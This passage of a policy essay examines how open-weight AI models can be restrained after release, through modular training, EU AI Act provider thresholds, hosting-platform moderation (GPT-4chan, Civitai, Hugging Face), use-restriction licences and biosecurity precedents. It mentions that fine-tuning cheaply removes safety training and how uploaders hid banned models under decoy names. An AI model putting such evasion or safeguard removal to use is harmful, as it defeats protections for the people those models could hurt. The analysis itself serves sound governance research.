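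Filters also miss some dangerous material. Modular training tries to deal with this by directing dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the model, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights. In July 2026, Anthropic described recent work of this kind with the research company AE Studio as promising. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested the approach by removing biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. When some of the text was wrongly labelled, the method balanced removing biology and keeping other knowledge better than filtering did. Restoring the biology took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a common method of removing knowledge from a finished model. However, this result is far from showing that the method would work on a leading model, which must remain useful to doctors without helping terrorists.

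Developers have had less success protecting a model after training it. In 2024 one group reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but later that year other researchers found that small changes to the test could make such safeguards fail. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues still thought that enough fine-tuning could undo any model's safeguards, and that developers could only hope to make doing so sufficiently burdensome.

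Better protection could still help a great deal. If it reduced the number of people able to make the harmful modification in the example from 1,000 to 10, the chance that a well-meaning person makes it would fall from 74% to 1.3%, and the release would be worth about 0.96 instead of −1.2. But if even one person succeeds and publishes the modified weights, everyone else can download them, and the protection no longer matters.

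### Who counts as a developer in the EU?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts many open models from some of the documentation. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

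Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A modifier who cannot find or estimate that figure should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data, but a modifier who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk takes on the full duties for such models.

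The threshold is a guide, not a strict legal limit, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications might reach it at first. For an original model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of that, or about seven times the computing used for the whole Covenant-72B run. The $200 that was more than enough to reverse a large open model's safety training buys roughly 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations at $2 an hour for an H100 chip, which is less than one twenty-thousandth of the threshold.

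Almost every adapter, compressed copy and version without safeguards falls below the threshold of one third of the original computing. The people who make them therefore do not become providers of a general-purpose model, though other rules still apply. Someone who builds a product for screening job applicants, for example, may have duties under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. A series of modifiers could also change a model a great deal while each stayed below the threshold. If ten people in turn each used a tenth of the original computing, together they would use as much as the original developer, but none would reach one third.

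For most derivatives, this is a reasonable result. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write like Jane Austen shouldn't have to test it for biological weapons risks. But compute is a poor measure of danger when a change that takes little of it can matter more than one that takes a lot. A threshold low enough to cover safeguard removal would also cover most harmless derivatives, and many of their makers would be hard to identify.

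The Act therefore relies mainly on the original developer. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that open weights are hard to monitor after release. The code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards beforehand, document their models clearly and tell later users about the risks. These measures are sensible, but they give the developer no power over those users. If the developer misjudges what they will do with its model, none of them has to repeat the developer's tests before publishing a more dangerous version.

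## Can hosting platforms hold back a model?

Developers have no control over the people who modify their released models, but many of those people publish their versions on a few websites, which can refuse to host them. The largest is Hugging Face, where people share more than 3 million models, according to Nvidia. It sets rules for uploads and can hide or delete those that break them. This can work well against people who would use a harmful model only if it were easy to get, but it does little against those who already have a copy or are willing to look elsewhere.

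### From warnings to removal

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan. He let the resulting chatbot, GPT-4chan, post on the same board more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers.

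*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how Hugging Face had no policy for such a case and had to work out its response in public. Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and made it harder for people without technical skills to use. The staff could not find a way to limit it to researchers, and eventually blocked it completely. This stopped downloads from that page, but people who had already downloaded the model still had it. Anyone could also repeat Kilcher's work, since he had started from a public model and a public collection of posts.

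Hosts can choose from several measures, all of which leave some way around them:

| What the host does | What it stops | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off use on the site | Trying the model in a browser | Download it and run it elsewhere |
| Asks for an account or contact details | Some casual downloads | Give a false name |
| Limits access to approved people | Downloads by everyone else | Get a copy from an approved person |
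| Hides the model from searches and rankings | Chance discovery | Follow a direct link |
| Deletes the model | Downloads from that page | Use or upload an existing copy |
| Bans the uploader | Uploads from that account | Open another account |

Requiring approval is the strictest of these measures that still lets some people download a model. Hugging Face did this for Meta's Llama 2, which only people with approved email addresses could download from the site. But as the leak of the first LLaMA showed, one approved person can pass the weights to everyone else.

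A host has much more power over a model that runs on the host's own machines. Hugging Face lets people build small applications called Spaces, which visitors can use without downloading anything. Hugging Face can end the use of a Space immediately by turning it off, just as a developer can end hosted access. Yet in July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics reported that only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any evidence of moderation. Seven of the nine most-used image-editing Spaces produced a fake nude in response to a simple request, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

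For AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), researchers also set up their own Spaces and monitored what people asked for. Of the requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise somebody. These figures describe users of image-editing tools, not Hugging Face users in general, but they show that the problem was easy to foresee. France's commissioner for children referred Hugging Face to the European Commission and two French authorities. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), a US senator asked what review the company carried out before such tools became public.

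Checking 3 million models in advance, at ten minutes each, would take one moderator about 250 working years. A host could start with the most popular models, since most models have few users.

Gorwa and Veale distinguish between judging a model by its intended use, by misuse that has already happened and by potential misuse. Hosts can judge intended use most easily, often from the model's name or description, and ten minutes may be enough to recognise a model advertised for making fake nudes. Judging potential misuse, such as whether a general model can attack a company's network, takes longer and requires the kind of testing that two government institutes did for Kimi K3. Özcan and colleagues note that Hugging Face also carries thousands of models without safeguards. The current rules are therefore a poor barrier to the releases that could do the most harm.

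### Civitai deletes its models of real people

Civitai, an American site for sharing image-generation models, opened in late 2022. Its rules soon forbade sexual images of real people, but users could still share models, many of them adapters, that imitated a particular person. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, explains that people got around the rules by downloading one model of a person and another of a sexual act, then combining them on their own computers. The victims included film stars, minor internet celebrities and private individuals.

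In May 2025, a payment company that Civitai did not name put pressure on the site. Civitai first made content showing real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money from it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. This did not satisfy the company, and Civitai had to suspend card payments from 23 May. It then announced that it would remove every model of a real person, citing the requirements of the payment companies it was negotiating with and new laws in the United States and Europe.

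Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich had been collecting data from Civitai for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, which covers more than 230,000 models. According to their records, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the change.

Users had begun copying the models as soon as they heard about the payment company's demands. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of them had reappeared on Hugging Face. The uploaders gave them names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on the site would not find them. People found them through a separate website that listed the original names and linked to the new copies.

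The copies on Hugging Face amounted to about a tenth of the deleted models. Others may have survived on other sites or on people's computers, but a member of the archiving project told Maiberg that there were many thousands they could not save. Civitai had made many models unavailable sooner than the archivists expected. A host that announces a removal weeks in advance gives people time to make copies, so a quick removal may be much more effective.

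Hugging Face could also have found many of the copies automatically. The separate website identified each model by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so Hugging Face could have compared the hashes of its files with those on the list of deleted models. Uploaders could have avoided detection by changing each file slightly, but this would have taken extra work.

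Instead, Hugging Face relied on people to report models. When journalists sent it links to the models they had found, it deleted some but left others online, along with the accounts of the most prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Its policy forbade sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly forbid models of real people. Two of the copied models imitated Vladimir Putin, which people might well have wanted for satire.

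### One willing host is enough

If each host independently has a 90% chance of refusing a particular model, the chance that at least one accepts it is 41% with five hosts and 88% with twenty. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies to hosts as well as developers, except when a host accepts the model merely for the traffic. Uploaders can improve on these odds by looking for the most permissive host. They can also use their own website or a file-sharing network, as happened with LLaMA.

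Deleting a model from its main host may greatly reduce the number of people who get it, even if it is still available elsewhere. Suppose that 10,000 people would download a harmful model from the main host, of whom 9,000 are curious and 1,000 are determined. If the host deletes the model, perhaps 5% of the curious people and 95% of the determined ones find it elsewhere. The number who get it then falls from 10,000 to 1,400, but only 50 of the determined people fail to get it.

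How much it helps to delete a model from its main host depends on the kind of harm. With fake nudes, each person who gives up may mean fewer victims, so reducing casual use is worthwhile even if the worst offenders continue. If a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, deleting the model from the main host would give little protection, because one determined person might be enough to cause a pandemic.

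A host's refusal also matters more for a very large model. At an assumed price of 5 cents per gigabyte, sending one copy of a 1.4-terabyte model would cost $70, and sending 1,000 copies would cost $70,000. A 100-megabyte adapter would cost less than a cent to send. File-sharing networks spread the cost of a large model among the people who download it, but downloads may be slow, and those people must trust that nobody has tampered with the files.

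Large developers also want their models to appear where other developers look for them. If Hugging Face asked Moonshot to wait two weeks for a safety test, Moonshot might agree in order to reach its users. Someone who only wanted to circulate a dangerous model would have no reason to wait. Hosts therefore have the most influence over developers who care about popularity and the least over people who don't care whether others discover the model's origin.

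Hosts can restrain uploaders more effectively if they all refuse at once. 404 Media (2025) reported that many Civitai users had moved their models to another site, Tensor.Art. In July, Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, citing similar pressure from payment companies, though it called the restrictions temporary. The hosts' decisions were no longer independent, so uploaders gained less from having several hosts. But this pressure works only on sites that need those companies' services, and it had not led Hugging Face to adopt a similar ban.

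### What nobody has measured

No published study seems to compare the number of fake sexual images before and after Civitai's removals. Maiberg quotes a prolific creator of such images who said the removals had affected them, but he expected they would slow people down only briefly. We can't tell from one person's complaint how many others stopped, found copies or made new models.

Download counts would not settle the matter either, because when a host deletes a model, the host's count stops rising whether people have lost interest or gone elsewhere. Researchers would need to count copies on other sites and track the number of abusive images over time. They could compare people whose models Civitai deleted with similar people whose models stayed online, although re-uploads under false names would make this difficult.

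Late removals are especially hard to assess. Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face in 2024, apparently after AI safety experts asked about its links to child abuse material, according to the experts' article in IEEE Spectrum. By then, people had been able to download it for well over a year, and many derivatives existed. Removing the original may have prevented some new misuse, but nobody knows how much.

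### Who might become the censor

A host with enough influence to restrain dangerous models can also suppress harmless ones. In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that made China's president, Xi Jinping, appear to sing, after receiving a request to take it down. It cited the licence of the software behind the model, which forbade political activities. Hugging Face at first hid the requester's identity, then said after press reports that the rights holder had made the request. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether official pressure was behind it. 404 Media reported that similar models of Joe Biden remained online.

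GitHub appears to have refused a 2021 request from Chinese authorities to remove similar software worldwide. Having several hosts therefore protected satire for the same reason that it weakens restrictions on abuse. Users can also challenge a removal. In 2020 GitHub removed a program for downloading YouTube videos when the music industry complained, but restored it after protests and legal advice.

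Payment companies are harder to avoid. A model needs only one willing host, but that host may need a payment company, a cloud provider and a company that manages its web address, and it could have to close if it lost any of them. If each of the three independently objected to 5% of harmless models, and the host gave in every time, the host would lose about 14% of its harmless models. Civitai's users could not vote on the payment company's demands, and the ban covered satire as well as abuse. Maiberg's reporting is strong evidence that Civitai needed stricter rules, but not that an unnamed payment company should write them.

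The worry about a single censor became more pressing on 3 September 2026, when Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion will go to Hugging Face's investors, and up to about $1 billion is in shares to retain employees, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. The deal needs regulators' approval, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. By late October, US Justice Department officials had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. These inquiries may not lead to any action.

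Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will accept models from every developer and will not require Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia could favour its own products in less obvious ways. Commenters cited in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) suggest that it could make models on the site run fastest on its hardware. Nvidia would also learn which models and datasets were becoming popular, as Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out. Hugging Face reportedly turned down an earlier $500 million investment from Nvidia because it wanted to remain neutral.

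An owner's interests can cast doubt on a hosting platform's decision, even a reasonable one. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed code that demonstrated how to attack Microsoft's Exchange email software. Criminals were already exploiting the flaws, which was a reason to remove the code. But security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix is available, and some suspected that GitHub was protecting its owner. GitHub later adopted a narrower policy aimed at attacks that used its own servers to deliver malicious software.

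Nvidia may be too permissive, because it sells the chips that people use to run open models, and deleting a popular but dangerous model could reduce those sales. But it also needs the US government's permission to sell its most advanced chips to China, so officials could have more influence over Hugging Face after the sale than before. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* reports that Nvidia has warned investors that government restrictions could harm the platform. If Hugging Face removed a Chinese model because Washington wanted it gone, copies would survive on other sites, but many American developers might never look there.

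## Can licences that forbid harmful uses hold back a model?

A licence formally applies to every copy of a model, whereas a host's rules apply only on its own site. Some developers therefore publish weights under a use-restriction licence, which lets anyone download the model but forbids listed uses. This takes the developer little effort and leaves ordinary users free to do almost anything. But once people have the weights, the licence restrains them only if they choose to obey it or someone can enforce it.

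### How a use-restriction licence works

The developer permits anyone to use, copy, modify and share the model, but attaches a list of forbidden uses. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must pass on the list too, so in principle it reaches every later user. Someone who breaks the terms can lose that permission.

The OpenRAIL family (short for "open responsible AI licence") follows this pattern. Stable Diffusion has such a licence, which forbids using the model to harass people or to spread false information in order to harm them. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that helps developers write similar licences. Each licence contains ten standard prohibitions, and developers can add up to fifteen more. People created 308 of these licences in fourteen months. They often chose clauses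 against deception and malware but seldom chose those about death or injury, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine a text generator hurting anyone. Such harm is easier to imagine now than in early 2025, because open models can now attack company networks.

Meta's own licence for Llama 4, the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), requires anyone who shares the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and a derivative's name must begin with "Llama". Users must also follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids military use, weapons development, malware and many other uses, as well as removing the model's safety measures. Meta can end the agreement with anyone who violates it, and that person must then delete the model.

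### Why the Open Source Initiative rejects these limits

The MIT and Apache licences, which come from ordinary software, let people use a model for any purpose. Those who share it mainly have to include the licence text and copyright notices.

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires the same freedom. As McDuff and colleagues explain, it builds on four long-standing freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study it, to share it and to share modified versions. A licence that forbids certain uses fails the first of these, however sensible the restrictions are. The Open Source Initiative therefore does not recognise Llama 4's licence, according to the OSAI Index, which tracks how open AI models are.

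This strictness has a practical justification, because a list of forbidden uses can also rule out legitimate ones. Meta's ban on malicious code could apply to a security team that writes a working attack to test its own network. Its ban on operating critical infrastructure might stop a water company from using Llama to run its pumps more safely. A developer that writes such a list also decides for every user which purposes are acceptable, and decentralists don't want one company to have that power.

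### From safety terms to revenue terms

Use restrictions spread quickly after Stable Diffusion appeared. In September 2022, 0.54% of the model pages on Hugging Face had an OpenRAIL licence, according to Gorwa and Veale. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) reports that by January 2024, licences of this type covered 24.0% of the 174,163 model pages that had any licence. By May 2025, according to McDuff and colleagues, they covered 12.1% of almost 650,000 such pages, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. The number of models with use restrictions therefore rose from about 42,000 to 79,000, while their share halved. The size of the fall in share is uncertain, because a count from April 2025 that grouped licences differently put the share at 19%.

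Some leading developers also dropped their restrictions. DeepSeek's V2 and V3 models had lists of forbidden uses, but the company published R1 under the MIT licence. OpenAI chose the Apache licence for gpt-oss. Other developers have since added conditions about money:

| Model | Released | Licence | Main conditions, apart from keeping notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | OpenRAIL | Forbidden uses |
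| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Meta's own | Forbidden uses; companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission; no use to improve other language models |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | MIT | None |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Meta's own | Forbidden uses; the same 700-million-user limit; "Llama" in the names of derivatives |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Modified MIT | Very successful products must display the model's name |
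| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Moonshot's own | Large companies that sell access need a separate agreement; very successful products must display the model's name |

Some of the commercial conditions were already in the Llama 2 licence. When the model came out, Fortune (2023) reported on the 700-million-user clause and the ban on using Llama 2 to improve rival models. Few companies have that many users, so the clause affected only Meta's largest competitors.

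Moonshot's conditions for K3 affect many more companies. Anyone who sells access to models as a service and earns more than $20 million a year must negotiate with Moonshot, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Companies can still use K3 internally or build it into a customer chatbot without an agreement. The blog Interconnected points out that nearly every cloud company that resells models will exceed the threshold. Moonshot wants up to 30% of the revenue in some of these agreements, according to a Reuters report cited by the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT.

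TechInformed's summary of the licence lists no conditions on harmful use, although K3 had attempted cyberattacks in government tests despite its safeguards. A cloud company that provides K3 to schools might have to give Moonshot part of its income, but a criminal group that runs K3 on rented machines would owe nothing.

Moonshot has an understandable reason for these terms. According to the technology site BestHub, Chinese cloud companies began selling cheap access to open models, which took customers from the developers who had paid to train them. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also tightened its licence in 2026 but kept personal and academic use free. Such terms may help developers afford to keep publishing weights, but they are not a safety measure.

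Licences could still help limit misuse of K3. The model is too large for most people to run, so many will use it through a cloud company that needs Moonshot's agreement. Moonshot could require those companies to watch for hacking and block the users responsible. This wouldn't affect anyone with enough hardware to run K3 privately, but it would restore some of the control a developer has over hosted access.

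### How often the terms disappear

A list of forbidden uses can influence later users only if it reaches them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined 362,424 links between a model on Hugging Face and a program on GitHub that used it. In 35.5% of them, the program's licence conflicted with the model's, usually because the programmer had chosen a permissive licence such as MIT and left out the model's restrictions. Programmers were least likely to keep licences written specially for AI models, including those that forbid certain uses. Only 0.4% of the programs that used models under such licences kept a licence of that kind.

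These figures probably overstate the problem. Many of the programs may contain only an instruction to download the model from Hugging Face, where its licence is still displayed. It is debatable whether sharing such a program counts as passing on the model at all. The result also depends heavily on how one defines a conflict. When the researchers applied the European Union's compatibility rules, which don't cover licences written for AI, they found conflicts in just 3.2% of cases.

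But the terms also disappear when people modify models. Laufer and colleagues found that modified models tend to have more permissive licences than the models they were built from. The original often has a Llama, OpenRAIL or Gemma licence (Gemma is Google's family of open models), and the modified version has a looser one. The person who changed the licence usually had no right to drop the restrictions, but someone who downloads the modified version may never learn that they existed.

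People often neglect even the simple duties of a permissive licence. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models with MIT, Apache or similar labels and found that 95.8% did not include the licence text. Of the programs that used a model with the proper notices, only 5.75% preserved them. This suggests that carelessness explains much of the omission, since hardly anyone gains by leaving out a copyright notice.

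All three studies measure licence paperwork, not how many people used a model for something its licence forbade, which nobody seems to have measured. Most of the people who no longer saw the terms would probably never have broken them. The missing terms matter most for careless users, who might have stopped if they had read them, and least for criminals, who would have ignored them.

### Who could enforce them?

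To enforce a licence, a developer must first find out that somebody has broken its terms. McDuff and colleagues call the available tools for this "severely lacking". Software can scan public code to see which programs use a model, but it can't tell whether someone is using the model to write fraudulent emails. If someone runs the weights on a private computer, the developer has nothing to scan. Hidden marks in a model's output might eventually help, but only if the output becomes public.

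Even a developer with proof might lose in court. A licence permits something that the licensor has the right to forbid, and Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that developers have that right over weights. US copyright protects what human authors create, whereas a training program sets the weights automatically. Courts might also regard the weights as purely functional, like instructions for turning inputs into outputs. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, people can copy them without a licence, so threatening to revoke it means little.

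A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but some American courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. Under Meta's agreement, anyone who uses Llama accepts the terms, even without clicking "I Accept", but a court might disagree if the person got the weights from a stranger. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building rival models to be even harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses.

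Their argument concerns US law, but it also matters to Llama users elsewhere because Meta's agreement applies California law worldwide. Jewitt and colleagues (2026) assume that copyright does apply, in which case users of a model that lacks its licence text may have no permission at all. A missing licence could therefore mean that nobody may use the model or that everybody may, depending on what courts decide about copyright.

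As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce licence terms against harmful uses, although people were openly using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent. Developers had suspended some accounts, but this works only when users access a model through a hosted service. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that produced such images. The case relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so it did not depend on whether Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, owned the model's weights or wanted to sue.

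Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should decide which uses of AI to forbid, because private terms can also suppress research and competition. California's AI Transparency Act combines legislation with licence terms. It requires some developers to mark AI-generated content, and their licences must require licensees to keep the marking system working. A developer that learns of a violation must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, but revocation doesn't delete anyone's copy.

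### Companies with something to lose

These legal doubts are less reassuring to an established company, because a lawsuit can ruin it before a court decides anything. Jewitt and colleagues' 2025 study gives the example of Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup that closed long before the judgment in a copyright case because it couldn't afford to keep defending itself. A large company may also comply because it wants the developer's next model or worries about how a violation would look to its customers.

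Such companies seem to take licences seriously. Databricks, a cloud company, lists the licences and use policies of the models it offers in its *Applicable model developer licenses and terms*, and tells customers that they are responsible for complying. It also forbids them to use Kimi models to build competing ones. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, has disclosed a revenue-sharing arrangement for K3, according to Exploring ChatGPT. Moonshot could expect others to pay too, because a cloud company has to advertise the models it sells.

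Meta's ban on military use of Llama gave American contractors a reason to wait for permission, but researchers linked to the Chinese military went ahead without it. When Reuters reported in 2024 that these researchers had adapted the model, Meta replied that the use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop them. Days later, Meta announced an exception for US defence agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin.

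A licence therefore reduces the number of people who might take a harmful step, but the people it deters tend to be more cautious. Suppose that 1,000 well-meaning people consider a modification worth −3 in Bostrom and colleagues' formula, and that a licence stops 900 of them. If all 1,000 were equally careful, the chance that somebody makes the modification would fall from 74% to 13%. If the 100 who ignore the licence were instead more optimistic than the rest by one standard deviation, the chance would fall only from 97% to 90%. If one of the 100 intends harm, the licence does not affect whether the modification happens.

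Like deletion by a hosting platform, a licence that deters cautious people is still useful against harms that grow with the number of users, such as fake nudes. It gives little protection against a danger that one person could cause alone, because it is unlikely to deter the most risk-tolerant person.

Even an enforceable licence covers only one developer's models. Llama's licence bans military use, but someone who wants a model for military work can choose R1 or one of Alibaba's many Qwen models, whose licences have no such ban. When several models are equally capable, the developer with the loosest terms in effect sets the terms for everyone. A licence also doesn't restrain the developer that writes it, who can still release a dangerous model with no restrictions.

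## What happened when single laboratories could publish dangerous biology?

Biologists faced the problem of irreversible release long before AI developers did. Once a laboratory publishes a way to make a virus more dangerous, nobody can withdraw the knowledge. Biologists have tried voluntary pauses, expert boards, conditions on funding and refusals by journals to publish. The pause that worked best came early, when only a few laboratories could do the experiments and most of the researchers knew one another.

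### A pause that held

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. The virologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the first conference on the dangers of such work, held in 1973, to Mertz's plan.

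Other researchers soon learned to combine DNA from different species, and called the result recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether altered bacteria that escaped could make people ill. *A Controversy On Tape* describes how scientists at another meeting in 1973 decided to tell the public about their concerns. The following year, as Resnik (2024) recounts in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, Berg and other leaders of the field called for a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments until they understood the risks better. Berg later said that scientists around the world had observed it.

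In February 1975, about 150 scientists and physicians met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the work. Only four participants were not scientists, according to one of the four in *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015). The participants agreed that the work could continue with precautions, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines that every institution receiving NIH money had to follow. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) adds that companies without NIH money complied voluntarily. In Europe, an existing scientific body, the European Molecular Biology Organization, helped to develop guidelines, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025).

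Restraint was easier for these scientists than it would be for AI developers today. An objector could find the people who could act and telephone them. Many of them relied on the same funder, and there was hardly any biotechnology industry to reward whoever went first. The pause took only a few months of their work. It also served their self-interest, because Berg and his colleagues "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", as Berg put it (quoted in *Trust in Science*). *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that the local regulation that followed around Boston helped the industry to grow there.

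Imperiale and Casadevall think that the fears of 1975 were greatly overstated, and the NIH later relaxed many of its rules. So the moratorium probably didn't prevent a disaster, but it shows that a small group can keep a promise to wait, and can lose little by waiting even if the danger turns out to be small. But the scientists at Asilomar mainly worried about accidents in their own laboratories, which they could prevent by taking care, whereas later disputes were about what strangers might do with published results.

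### Mousepox, polio and the 1918 influenza

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that a modified mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that somebody could make a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2018) reports that the Australian government judged it safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise create something worse by mistake. The researchers and the journal's editors had no access to secret information about who might have smallpox (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*), so they could not fully assess the danger.

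Most of the objections came after publication. Another group at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. Other experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough. It also prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Nobody is known to have used it to make a weapon.

Lewis and colleagues also mention stories of researchers who destroyed their virus stocks after similarly alarming results. If the stories are true, the public record is misleading because it leaves out the groups that kept quiet.

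The next dispute involved even fewer people. In 2002 a team at Stony Brook in New York reported in *Science* that it had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. The Pentagon's research agency had funded the work, but no outside board had to approve the paper, so the decision lay with the team and the journal. The geneticist Craig Venter called the work irresponsible, and a member of Congress proposed a resolution criticising the journal, but by then the paper was public. The team said it wanted to warn people that a virus could return even after eradication. That warning was sound, and no known attack has followed publication.

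In 2004 the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise on research that people could misuse. In 2005 officials asked the board to review a paper in which government scientists and their colleagues described reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed at least 50 million people. The review came shortly before publication, and the board unanimously supported publishing. But Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had objected. Soon afterwards, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy protested in the *New York Times* that the virus's genome was in effect the design of a weapon. Scientists have since used the virus to study why it was so deadly and to test vaccines, and there is no known case of misuse or escape.

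That year, according to Holtcamp, the US health department asked another journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, not to publish a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply. The journal published it anyway, arguing that open inquiry makes the public safer.

### A board that changed its mind

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

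In December all 23 members of the US advisory board voted to recommend that the journals leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. The board had no legal power to stop publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The journals and both teams agreed to its request anyway, although *Science* wanted a written plan for giving the details to scientists who needed them. In January, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted a year.

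Twenty-two scientists and officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2012 and called for full publication. At the end of March, the US board considered revised papers and reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish one in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other. Most members now thought the research less dangerous than it had first appeared. But one of them, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that the board had also found no workable way to share the missing details, because no agency was willing to decide who could see them. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed the reversal, complained that the March meeting's agenda and speakers had been chosen to produce that result.

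The outcome of the second vote depended on the decision rule. A majority was enough to recommend publication, but a third of the members were opposed, so a requirement for unanimity would have blocked the paper. The choice of members also mattered, because the board advised the US government while a pandemic could have killed people anywhere. The Dutch government also made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad. It granted the licence, and both papers appeared in 2012.

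Supporters of publication argued that health authorities needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. Lewis and colleagues take this benefit seriously but say the dispute over publication was never really settled. No known attack or outbreak came from either paper, and it is hard to measure how much the papers improved surveillance.

### Horsepox

In 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta created horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not make people ill, and Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which funded the work, hoped to turn the virus into a safer smallpox vaccine. But the experiment showed how someone might recreate smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, and hardly anyone is now immune to it.

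According to Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, the university's biosafety officers approved the experiment. Such officers mainly protect laboratory staff and neighbours from infection, but the main danger here was the information. Evans belonged to the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, yet he did not ask for its approval and told it only after he had finished (Inglesby, 2018). American rules on dangerous research did not apply either, because horsepox was not on the list of viruses that required review and the rules covered only research that the US government funded, according to Lentzos (2018) in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*

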